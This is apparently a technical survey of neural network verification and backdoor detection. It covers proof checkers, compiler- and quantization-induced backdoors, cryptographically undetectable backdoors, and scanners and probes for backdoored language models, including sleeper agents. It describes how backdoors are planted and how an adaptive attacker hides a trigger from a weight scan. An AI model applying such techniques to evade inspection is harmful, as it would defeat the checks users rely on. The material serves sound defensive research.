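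The lemma concerns sets of linear inequalities that no numbers can satisfy. For any such set, there are multipliers, none of them negative, that turn the inequalities into an obvious contradiction when someone multiplies and adds them. For example, no x and y satisfy both of these:

- x + y ≥ 3
- 2x + 2y ≤ 5

Moving everything to one side gives x + y − 3 ≥ 0 and 5 − 2x − 2y ≥ 0. Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives −1 ≥ 0, which is false. The multipliers 2 and 1 are therefore a complete proof that no x and y satisfy both inequalities, and checking them takes far less work than finding them.

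The small network from the first section needs only two cases. Both pixels range over [0.4, 0.6], and a bad input is one where score B is at least as high as score A.

- **If h2 is off**, a bad input must satisfy 0.2 − x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Adding the limits x1 − 0.4 ≥ 0 and x2 − 0.4 ≥ 0 gives −0.6 ≥ 0.
- **If h2 is on**, a bad input must satisfy x1 − 3·x2 + 0.2 ≥ 0. Adding 0.6 − x1 ≥ 0 and three times x2 − 0.4 ≥ 0 gives −0.4 ≥ 0.

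The proof consists of the split on h2 and two sets of multipliers, (1, 1, 1) for one case and (1, 1, 3) for the other. A checker confirms that the inequalities match the network and the property, that the two cases cover every possibility, and that each set of multipliers produces a contradiction. If the 3 were a 2, the x2 terms wouldn't cancel and the checker would reject the proof, even though the property is true.

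The checker doesn't need to search, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one set of multipliers grows in proportion to the sizes of the inequalities and of the numbers in them. The number of cases can still grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues tested the system on 113 properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The checker rejected the proofs for only 77 of more than 1.46 million final cases, probably because of rounding inside Marabou. A slower but more reliable solver then proved each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, confirming Marabou's conclusions in those cases.

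Proofs can be large because Marabou records many intermediate results that it never uses. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove the unused results by tracing which ones the final contradictions depend on. This made proofs 37 to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88%, while adding 7 to 20% to the verifier's running time.

### A checker with its own proof

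The original checker was an ordinary C++ program, which could also contain bugs or rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025). The new checker calculates with exact numbers, and they used Imandra to prove that whenever it accepts a proof, no bad input exists.

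The argument starts at the ends of the branches, where the Farkas lemma rules out a bad input. Any bad input at a branching point would also have to appear in one of its two cases, so if neither case contains one, the branching point doesn't either. Repeating this step back to the original question rules out a bad input there too.

The Imandra checker accepted all 456 proofs in the tests, which left out proofs of 5 megabytes or more. The proofs were about two networks, a vehicle-collision network with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32. The Imandra checker took about 25 seconds per proof. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds to find each proof, and the C++ checker took at most 0.03 seconds to check it.

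A checked proof protects against errors in the verifier, but three problems remain:

- **Rounding in the deployed network.** The proof covers the network with exact numbers, however precisely the checker calculates.
- **The wrong specification.** Suppose the proof covers pixel values between 0.4 and 0.6, but the finished product supplies brightness on a scale of 0 to 255. The proof is valid for inputs that the network hardly ever receives.
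- **The wrong file.** The checker confirms a property of the network described in the query, which may differ from the one in service. In the 2022 version, Marabou also simplified the query before it started recording the proof, so an error at that stage could go unnoticed.

In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the last two problems by using a single description of the network's calculation to run the network, analyse it and check certificates from other tools. The description is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. This helps prevent ordinary mistakes, such as verifying a network that pads its images differently from the one that runs. But the proof does not cover the low-level programs that run on graphics processors.

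### What compilers and quantization change

A deep-learning compiler turns a network into a faster program for particular hardware, partly by merging or reordering calculations. For example, it may replace (0.1·x + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1 with 0.1·x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their computed results differ.

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared three image classifiers before and after compilation with three widely used compilers. Compilation always changed the scores slightly, by no more than about one millionth, but it didn't change the predicted class on any of the 100 test images for each network.

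These small differences can still matter. The researchers also made networks that passed four backdoor detectors before compilation. After compilation with an official, unmodified compiler, the backdoor trigger worked on every image. Predictions on clean images stayed exactly the same, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

They also looked for triggers in 100 popular models with no known tampering, and found them in 31. This is weaker evidence of danger, because they started from inputs on which two classes were nearly tied, so a tiny change was enough to alter the model's answer.

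Quantization makes larger changes than compilation. Suppose it rounds every weight and constant in the small network to the nearest multiple of 0.03. The weights of 1 inside h1 and h2 become 0.99, the 2 in score B becomes 2.01 and the constant 0.2 becomes 0.21. At (0.7, 0.301), where the original network only just outputs A, the quantized one outputs B, because score B is 1.004 and score A is 0.991.

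In the square from 0.4 to 0.6, A still wins everywhere, but its smallest lead falls from 0.4 to about 0.38. The old certificate doesn't prove that A still wins, so the inspector needs a new proof or one of the transfer methods from the previous section. Chen and colleagues note that earlier researchers have made networks whose backdoors appear only after quantization. A clean result for the original file therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor in the quantized network.

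### Backdoors in the architecture

The hidden branches mentioned earlier can survive retraining because they are part of the network's computation graph, which specifies the operations and how they are connected. Retraining changes only the parameters.

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the first attack of this kind in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). Their network classified 80.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without the trigger and 10% with it, which is no better than guessing among the ten classes. They then discarded all the parameters and retrained the same architecture on photographs of faces. The trigger still reduced its accuracy to chance.

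The extra operations are visible in the graph, but people can overlook them. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. A malicious compiler or conversion tool can also insert a branch after the review, so the source code and parameters remain clean. Automated scanners have flagged suspicious branches in public models, although nobody has publicly shown that a trigger can activate them.

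A proof about the complete graph covers any added branch, but only for inputs in the region the proof addresses. An inspector who loads the supplier's parameters into their own copy of a standard architecture would verify a network without the branch. This is a useful precaution if the inspector's copy also goes into service, but the proof doesn't apply to the supplier's graph if that is deployed instead.

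### A procedure for the inspector

The inspector can close many of these gaps by doing the work in the right order:

1. **Finish changing the network.** Complete any fine-tuning, pruning and quantization first. Then export the full graph and compare its operations with the expected architecture. If the verifier can't handle an operation, don't delete it to make the proof work.
2. **Fix how the network will run.** Record the number format, hardware, compiler, library versions and number of inputs per batch. Choose settings that always add numbers in the same order, if the hardware allows it.
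3. **Verify the final version.** Use the network that will actually run, with the same input scaling and other preparation. Few verifiers can read compiled code, so this will often mean verifying the graph that goes into the compiler.
4. **Limit the remaining differences.** If rounding and compilation can change each score by at most δ, a proved lead of more than 2δ is enough to preserve the answer. For the small network's lead of 0.4, δ must be below 0.2. This has to be a proved limit for the whole region, because measurements on ordinary images can miss a backdoor that appears only after compilation.
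5. **Check the proof independently.** Use a separate checker, preferably one with its own proof of correctness, and build its copy of the query directly from the final file. Someone should also read the property and confirm that it describes the behaviour that matters.
6. **Record the hashes.** Include the parameters, graph, preparation code and compiled program, and store the hashes with the proof and the settings from step 2. Check them again each time the network is loaded, since an attacker could replace a file after the inspection.

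An inspector can do most of this for a small ReLU network with existing tools. For a large network on graphics processors, the fourth step is usually the hardest, because the available bounds on rounding error are too loose or don't cover the operations involved. In that case, the inspector should describe the certificate as a proof about the exported graph, not about the running system.

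## Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Even a correct proof about the right file covers only the property proved. For some backdoors, no efficient method can prove the property that matters or find any other sign of tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest trainer can plant such backdoors, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

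In their example, a bank hires a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate network and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out how to change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the network approves it. It then sells this service to applicants.

### What "undetectable" means

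The definition compares an honest training procedure, which produces only a network, with an attacker's procedure, which produces a network and a key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change almost any input so that the network gives the opposite answer. Both procedures use random numbers, so each can produce many different networks.

A test either flags a network or passes it. The test's advantage is the share of backdoored networks it flags minus the share of honest networks it flags. If it flags 60% of backdoored networks and 10% of honest ones, its advantage is 0.5. A test that flags networks at random has an advantage of zero.

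A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, which plays the same role as key length in encryption. "Negligible" means that the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction of this kind as n grows. The definition has two main versions:

- **Black-box undetectability** covers tests that have only query access to the network.
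- **White-box undetectability** covers tests that receive the complete network, including its structure and every parameter.

An inspector who has the file can run white-box tests, so only a white-box undetectable backdoor is sure to escape them.

### Which networks the theorems cover

Goldwasser and colleagues proved three main results:

| Networks covered | What the test can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
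| Any network, however trained | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer of random cosine neurons | The whole network and its training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | The whole network and its training data | Sparse PCA is hard |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. They are enough to build digital signatures, which the black-box result uses. The backdoored network checks whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the network gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives the original network's answer. Without the attacker's private key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the two networks differ.

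An inspector who has the file may notice the signature check, but a search for a fixed trigger won't find one. The signature depends on the rest of the input, so the attacker needs a different signature for each input. Pham and Sun's method could correctly prove that no single stamp works on this network.

The white-box results don't require any extra components in the network. They cover networks whose hidden weights are random numbers that stay fixed during training, so only the output layer learns from data. The attacker follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

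In the cosine version, the key is a secret list of numbers that the attacker adds to the input. The hidden weights look like ordinary random numbers, but adding the key shifts every cosine by almost exactly a whole number of cycles plus a half. For example, a neuron at 0.1 of a cycle outputs 0.81, and a shift of 3.5 cycles changes this to −0.81. Every hidden neuron changes sign, so the final score does too, which flips the answer.

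A test that could recognise these weights would also solve a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of such problems. For the ReLU version of the backdoor, the hard problem is sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern among a few of many variables in noisy data.

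Unlike the signature backdoor, the cosine backdoor can be used by anyone who sees one input before and after the attacker changes it. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so subtracting the original input from the changed one gives the key. Training also adjusts the hidden weights in most modern networks. Goldwasser and colleagues present the white-box results as a proof of concept.

Later papers extend white-box undetectability to larger networks, under other assumptions or with weaker guarantees. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers networks that the developer has deliberately scrambled. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cover pre-trained image classifiers.

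### Why verifiers must fail on honest networks too

White-box undetectability limits every fast verifier, including future ones. Suppose a sound verifier tries to prove that no change to a given input, up to a certain size, alters the network's answer, and that the attacker's changes fall within that size. On a backdoored network this property is false, so the verifier never certifies it.

Suppose the verifier certifies 30% of honest networks of the same kind. An inspector who flagged every network that failed would catch all the backdoored networks and wrongly flag 70% of the honest ones, which is an advantage of 0.3. But the theorem allows only a negligible advantage, so the verifier must also fail to certify almost all honest networks.

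Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. The argument doesn't show why the verifier fails, though. The honest networks may be robust in a way that no fast method can prove, or they may not be robust at all.

For the cosine networks, the second explanation seems to be right. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that an attacker without the key can efficiently construct stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The same attack must work about equally often on honest networks, because otherwise its success rate would reveal which networks had the backdoor. Honest cosine networks are therefore fragile too, and a verifier is right not to certify them. The backdoor remains undetectable, but it gives its owner little advantage over other attackers.

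### Small networks and certifiable training

The theorem applies only to efficient tests, so it does not rule out detection by a slow, complete verifier. Running one is practical for small networks, such as those for ACAS Xu. The theorem limits how often a fast verifier can succeed, but a completed certificate is valid regardless of who trained the network.

A complete verifier can take too long to run on larger networks. If a network checks for a 256-bit signature, a verifier looking for a harmful input has to find a valid signature or prove that none exists. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible bit combinations, and a shortcut that found a valid one quickly would break the signature scheme.

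Training networks to be certifiable can also rule out undetectable backdoors. If a fast verifier can certify a substantial share of the honest networks that a training method produces, then no white-box undetectable backdoor can exist for that method within the certified distance, because a backdoored network would not get the certificates that honest ones get.

Murray's certifier covered nearly all MNIST test inputs, so a backdoor that worked on those images within the certified distance would cost the trainer their certificates. It covered far fewer inputs on CIFAR-10, so a backdoor there could work on more inputs without losing any certificates. An attacker can also use changes larger than the certified distance, such as a visible patch.

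A robustness certificate has to cover the whole network. The cosine backdoor works even if the trainer uses a certifiably robust method for the output layer. The key reverses every hidden neuron, which is a far larger change than such a method is designed to withstand. Users with only query access can't rely on certifiable training either, because a trainer can add the signature backdoor to any network.

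### Backdoors that survive unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that even a test with unlimited time can barely detect. They measure the difference between honest and backdoored networks by total variation distance, which is the largest possible gap between the share of backdoored networks a test flags and the share of honest ones it flags. If the distance is 0.05, a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest networks can catch at most 6% of backdoored ones.

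Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

- **A random first layer.** The first layer multiplies the n input values by a fixed matrix of Gaussian random numbers to produce m values, where m is much smaller than n. Training doesn't change this matrix.
- **Limited distortion afterwards.** The remaining layers can't stretch or shrink distances too much. This excludes the ordinary ReLU but allows the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. It also means that no later layer can reduce the number of values.
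- **Whole-number inputs.** Inputs are integers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Apart from a logarithmic factor, the total variation distance is then at most about √(m/n). This bound doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption.

Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one lets an attacker change an input greatly while barely changing the output. The key is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, which the attacker adds to the input, either as it is or scaled up. The attacker could use this to make a heavily altered image match a stored one in a recognition system. The key doesn't let the attacker choose the output, so it couldn't make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

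Honest networks contain such pairs of inputs too. Suppose the first layer turns 100 input values into 10. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible lists of 100 entries that are each +1 or −1. A random list has roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a given one of the 10 values about a thousand times smaller than usual, so it has a chance of about 10⁻³⁰ of doing this to all ten. Around one of the possible lists should therefore succeed.

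The attacker chooses the list first and then draws a random matrix that fits it. A user who starts with the matrix would have to search for a suitable list, which is infeasible if the usual lattice assumptions hold. The two kinds of network therefore look almost the same, but somebody knows the list for the backdoored one.

Even slow verification doesn't help with this backdoor. If an inspector used a complete verifier to check that no two different inputs get nearly equal outputs, it would find counterexamples in honest networks too. An exhaustive search would find a suitable list of +1s and −1s, but it wouldn't show that anyone had planted it.

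### How much the key is worth

To measure what the owner gains, Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength. They take the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve with any two inputs, and divide it by the largest difference between two inputs that the owner makes with the key. A strength above 1 means that the owner can do something that outsiders can't. The strength is at least about

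2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β),

where β is the most that the later layers can stretch a distance divided by the least. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and a first layer that produces 100 values, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000. Even if β is 10¹⁰, the strength is about 10¹⁷.

In the same example √(m/n) is 0.1, so an inspector may still have a small advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test that achieves an advantage of this order by adding up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. For these sizes, the total averages 1,000,000 in an honest network and about 999,900 in a backdoored one, but it typically varies by about 1,400 between networks. A cut-off halfway between the averages would flag about 51.4% of backdoored networks and 48.6% of honest ones.

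An inspector can learn almost nothing about a single network from this. But with 1,000 independently trained networks from one supplier, the combined shift would exceed two standard deviations. The 2022 definition requires a negligible advantage, so this backdoor doesn't strictly meet it, although even an inspector with unlimited computing power couldn't do much better than the simple test. A larger ratio of n to m makes the advantage smaller.

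The experiments are preliminary. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, with a first layer that reduces n = 784 pixels to m = 256 values. A simple classifier using that layer's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints don't prevent useful learning. The theorem guarantees very little at this size, because √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is about 8, far below √(nm), which is 448. The researchers did not estimate the total variation distance for this network.

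Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how hard it is to find a planted list in a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted list gave an output of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms found lists with outputs of length 0.03 to 0.13. This suggests that a planted list is very hard to match in practice, but the planted values were much smaller than the undetectability theorem allows for. They think that efficient tests may still miss such backdoors, but they haven't proved it.

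### Verifiable training with trusted randomness

If an inspector can't find a backdoor, the user can try to prevent the trainer from planting one. In verifiable training, the trainer supplies a proof that they ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The user can check the proof much faster than they could repeat the training.

The proof must also cover the random numbers, because the white-box backdoors tamper with nothing else. It isn't enough for the trainer to publish these numbers, since efficient tests can't tell the tampered ones from honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three solutions:

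- The user supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that they drew the numbers correctly.
- Several servers generate the numbers together, which is safe as long as at least one is honest.

In a simple version of the last method, each server commits to a secret random bit, and then they all reveal their bits. The result is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. One honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others had to commit before they saw its bit.

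The main drawback is that producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Verifiable training also suits only users who know exactly which algorithm they want and need someone else's computers to run it. A user who hires a company for its expertise can't specify the procedure in advance, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

### Why further training may not remove a backdoor

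Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can make a backdoor survive even if the user trains the delivered network a little further on clean data. They prove that anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard method of training.

The converted network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. Gradient descent measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two still determine the majority, so every measured response is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged.

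An inspector with the file could notice the three copies. The proof also uses neurons that output only 0 or 1. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far the white-box backdoors can be made to survive further training.

### Adding noise to each input

Another defence applies randomized smoothing, described earlier as a way to certify training, to the finished network. The user averages the outputs for the noisy copies instead of taking the most common answer.

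Goldwasser and colleagues prove two bounds for networks whose output lies between −1 and 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

- The averages for two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most about 3.84 × r/σ.
- The average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values and L is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes with the input.

The first bound holds for any network, even a maliciously designed one. The second holds only if the correct answer changes smoothly and the inputs are spread evenly over some region.

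For images, the two bounds together guarantee little. If pixels range from 0 to 1, any two images are at most √d apart, so a correct answer that ranges from −1 to 1 must have an L of at least 2/√d. The second bound is then at least 4σ. The error can't exceed 2, so the second bound is useless once σ reaches 0.5. At that noise level, the first bound rules out a complete reversal of the output only for changes smaller than 0.26, while turning one black pixel white is a change of 1.

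Users can choose a noise level and measure the accuracy on test images, which may be much better than the bound. They have to run the network many times for each answer. According to the paper's formula, about 106,000 noisy copies are enough to be 99% sure that the average is within 0.01 of its true value, and about 1,060 are enough for a margin of 0.1.

An attacker who knows the noise level can compensate with larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could also make the signature backdoor resist noise. In the extreme case, the user might need so much noise that the network becomes useless even on clean inputs.

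Adding noise to the input also fails if the attacker targets particular inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority whose fraud detector always clears the people on a secret list. The trainer can make the network give the wrong answer for a chosen tax return and for everything close to it. Every noisy copy then gets the wrong answer too, while the network's overall accuracy barely changes.

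### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper proposes a defence in which the user works out the answer for a suspicious input from the network's answers on random inputs outside its neighbourhood. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. A network that is accurate on average must be right on most of those random inputs, and the user can check its average accuracy with a small random sample.

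This works only if the correct answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose they are close to a linear function of the input. The user picks two random points on a straight line through the input, runs the network on both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the correct answer for the input. If the input is at position 0 and the network returns 7 at position 3 and 9 at position 4, the answer at position 0 should be 1. The network's own output at position 0 doesn't affect this result, because the user never runs the network on that point.

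The user repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, in case the attacker has corrupted a few of the points. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many values each input has, and the method needs no correctly labelled data. Learning a linear function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to the number of input values.

The main drawback is that small errors grow. If the network had returned 9.1 instead of 9, the calculated answer would have been 0.7, an error three times as large as the network's. With many input values, random points tend to lie far from the input being checked, and the errors grow much more. To guarantee an answer within 0.1 when there are 100 input values, the network must be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. The attacker can also control where the answer falls within the permitted margin. An improved version prevents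 the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, but it requires the noise in the correct answers to be harmless.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also describe a way to clean a whole network when each input is a list of yes-or-no values and the correct answers depend mainly on a few strong patterns, as in shallow decision trees. The user queries the suspect network to learn which patterns matter, then measures the strength of each on fresh, correctly labelled data. The new network built from these measurements depends on the correct data and not on the attacker's choices.

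Both methods guarantee that the result is essentially the same whether or not the original network had a backdoor, but not that every individual answer is correct. They assume that inputs are spread evenly over the range of possible values, which isn't true of photographs.

No method of this kind can work for every type of data, so the user has to know something about the correct answers in advance. The method must also need fewer resources than training a new network, because a user with enough correct data could discard the suspect network and train another. The 2024 paper extends the linear method to polynomials, but the errors can then grow by a factor of roughly n to the power of the degree, where n is the number of input values. For a polynomial of degree 3 with 784 input values, that factor is about 480 million.

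## Checking large language models

The proofs in the earlier sections cover small networks, mostly image classifiers. Many networks people download today are language models with billions of parameters, and no verifier can prove that such a model has no trigger. Inspectors instead use scanners that search for the traces known backdoors tend to leave.

### Why trigger proofs don't carry over to text

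Pham and Sun's method works because brightness is a continuous range, so one pair of bounds covers every value a pixel can take. Tokens don't form such a range, because a model's vocabulary is a numbered list in which neighbouring tokens may be unrelated. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, so a verifier could draw a box around all the embeddings. But nearly every point in that box would correspond to no token, so the bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything.

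The inspector could also try triggers one by one. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the inspector can run 1,000 prompts a second. Trying every one-token trigger at one place in one prompt would take 100 seconds, and the result would be as good as a certificate for that small set of inputs. Trying every two-token trigger would take 116 days, and trying all 10²⁵ five-token triggers would take about 300 trillion years. An attacker can also put the trigger anywhere in the text, make it longer, or base it on meaning instead of fixed wording, such as any mention of a certain year.

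Attention makes each proof harder too. At each token, the model scores the tokens it can draw on, uses softmax to convert the scores into shares that add up to 1, and takes an average of the information from those tokens, weighted by the shares. A ReLU network multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, but in attention the shares and the information both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound products of two uncertain quantities.

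For example, suppose the model averages over two tokens that both carry the value 10. The average is always 10, whatever share each token gets. If the scores are 1 and 0 and each can move by 1, the first share lies between 0.27 and 0.95 and the second between 0.05 and 0.73. A verifier that stores these ranges separately puts the average anywhere from 3.2 to 16.8, because it allows both shares to be low or high at once. More precise verifiers track how the shares are related but still lose some precision at each layer.

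*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs attention networks that are robust by design, as test cases for verifiers. The robustness proof shows what a proof about attention has to control. It first establishes that no permitted change to the input alters which token gets the highest score in each row of the attention table. It then bounds how far the layer's output can move, and checks that the remaining layers can't amplify that movement enough to change the answer. The designers choose the weights to meet these conditions, but the weights of a downloaded model were not chosen this way.

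The inspector also needs a property to prove. For a classifier, the property can simply be that the model never outputs the target class, but there is no agreed formula for harmful text. A command that deletes a folder may be an attack in one conversation and what the user asked for in another. An inspector can specify narrower properties, such as "the next token is never this word", but an attacker has many other ways to do harm.

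The two small image transformers in the 2026 verification competition indicate the current scale of formal proofs. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger than either of them. Researchers are still working on tighter bounds, for instance in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). But even a proof that covered slight changes to every embedding in a prompt would do little to rule out triggers, because a small region around one token's embedding may contain no other token's embedding.

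### Reconstructing likely triggers

A scanner can avoid searching the whole vocabulary if the model reveals parts of the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. They found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does:

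1. It prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the outputs often contain whole poisoned examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious sequences.
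4. It tries those ten on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the output sharply.

A recurring string of 50 tokens gives only 136 candidates in step 3, compared with 10²⁵ for a blind search.

The ranking combines three measurements. When a trigger is present, attention from the question's tokens to the trigger is unusually weak, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The model's next-token predictions also become more concentrated, which Bullwinkel and colleagues measure using entropy. Entropy is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if only one is possible. Finally, the model's usual answer becomes improbable. A candidate would look suspicious if it lowered the probability of a token in that answer from 0.5 to 0.001.

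The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In tests on one of the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The main test used models that repeat a hostile sentence when they see the trigger. The table shows the results.

| Models | Backdoored models tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
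| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from the public repository Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, where the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner detected five of six models. It missed backdoors when the trigger didn't stand out among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten.

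The team poisoned 39 of the 41 models itself, all with the same trigger and the same hostile sentence, so the test mostly measures how well the scanner finds that one backdoor in different models, not how well it finds backdoors in general. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

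Step 4 again requires the inspector to define harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. An inspector worried about something else, such as a model leaking passwords, would have to design a new score. A clean result is therefore evidence against a fixed trigger that the model memorised in training and that causes a kind of behaviour the inspector measured. The scanner would probably do worse if an attacker planted the backdoor by editing the weights directly, because the model would have no poisoned examples to memorise.

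Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector already knows the harmful action and wants to find its trigger, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

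### Reading internal activations

Another kind of check examines a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes a prompt. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* introduced a simple version for models that the company had deliberately backdoored. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous and recorded its activations, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and a probe measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along it.

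Suppose the activations have only two numbers, (2, 5) for "yes" and (0, 5) for "no". The difference is (2, 0). A prompt with activations (1.8, 3) scores 2 × 1.8 + 0 × 3 = 3.6, and one with (0.1, 7) scores 0.2. With a threshold of 2, the probe flags the first prompt and passes the second.

Anthropic's probes reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt on which the model is about to misbehave scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, not the share of bad prompts detected. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of exactly 99% that catches 90% of the bad prompts also flags about 2% of normal ones, which would produce many false alarms in a busy service.

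A probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger is in the prompt. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger and tests the model on ordinary prompts will get a clean result whether or not there is a backdoor. Probes are more useful as monitors on a running system, because the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor.

If the inspector has the base model, they can compare its activations with those of the fine-tuned version. Sachin Kumar's study, described by AI Engineer (2026), does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. ZenML's *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using Activation Difference Analysis* (2026) reports perfect precision, meaning that every alarm was correct, but a detector can achieve this while missing many triggered prompts. The test also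 covered only one backdoor, in which mentions of a year made the model write database code that attackers could exploit.

Two studies from the French research institute Inria, both using triggers that make a model switch language, suggest why the signals are hard to interpret. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and identified the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger. Three to six of these were also among the ten heads most involved in choosing the output language normally. The backdoor doesn't have separate components that an inspector could find and remove, although the researchers think detectors could use the overlap.

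*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examines individual features in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some features inside the attention and feed-forward layers responded reliably to the trigger, which makes them good detectors, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Features in the main stream of activations between layers had more effect, and suppressing some of them did stop the change. An inspector who finds a feature that reliably detects the trigger may therefore still not have found the part that causes the behaviour.

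### Scanning weights and adapters

An inspector can scan a model's weights without running the model, and so needs no trigger or prompts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses a fine-tuned model's weights to calculate a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards.

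Khilar then tested an attacker who knows which parts of the model the scan covers. The scan recovered none of the 16 triggers, compared with 14 of 14 before. In eight of the models, the attacker only added noise to hide the trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time. In the other eight, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. A better way of combining the scores might recover these triggers, until attackers adapt to it. The recovery rate also doesn't show how often the scan would flag a token in a clean model, which an inspector needs to know before acting on an alarm.

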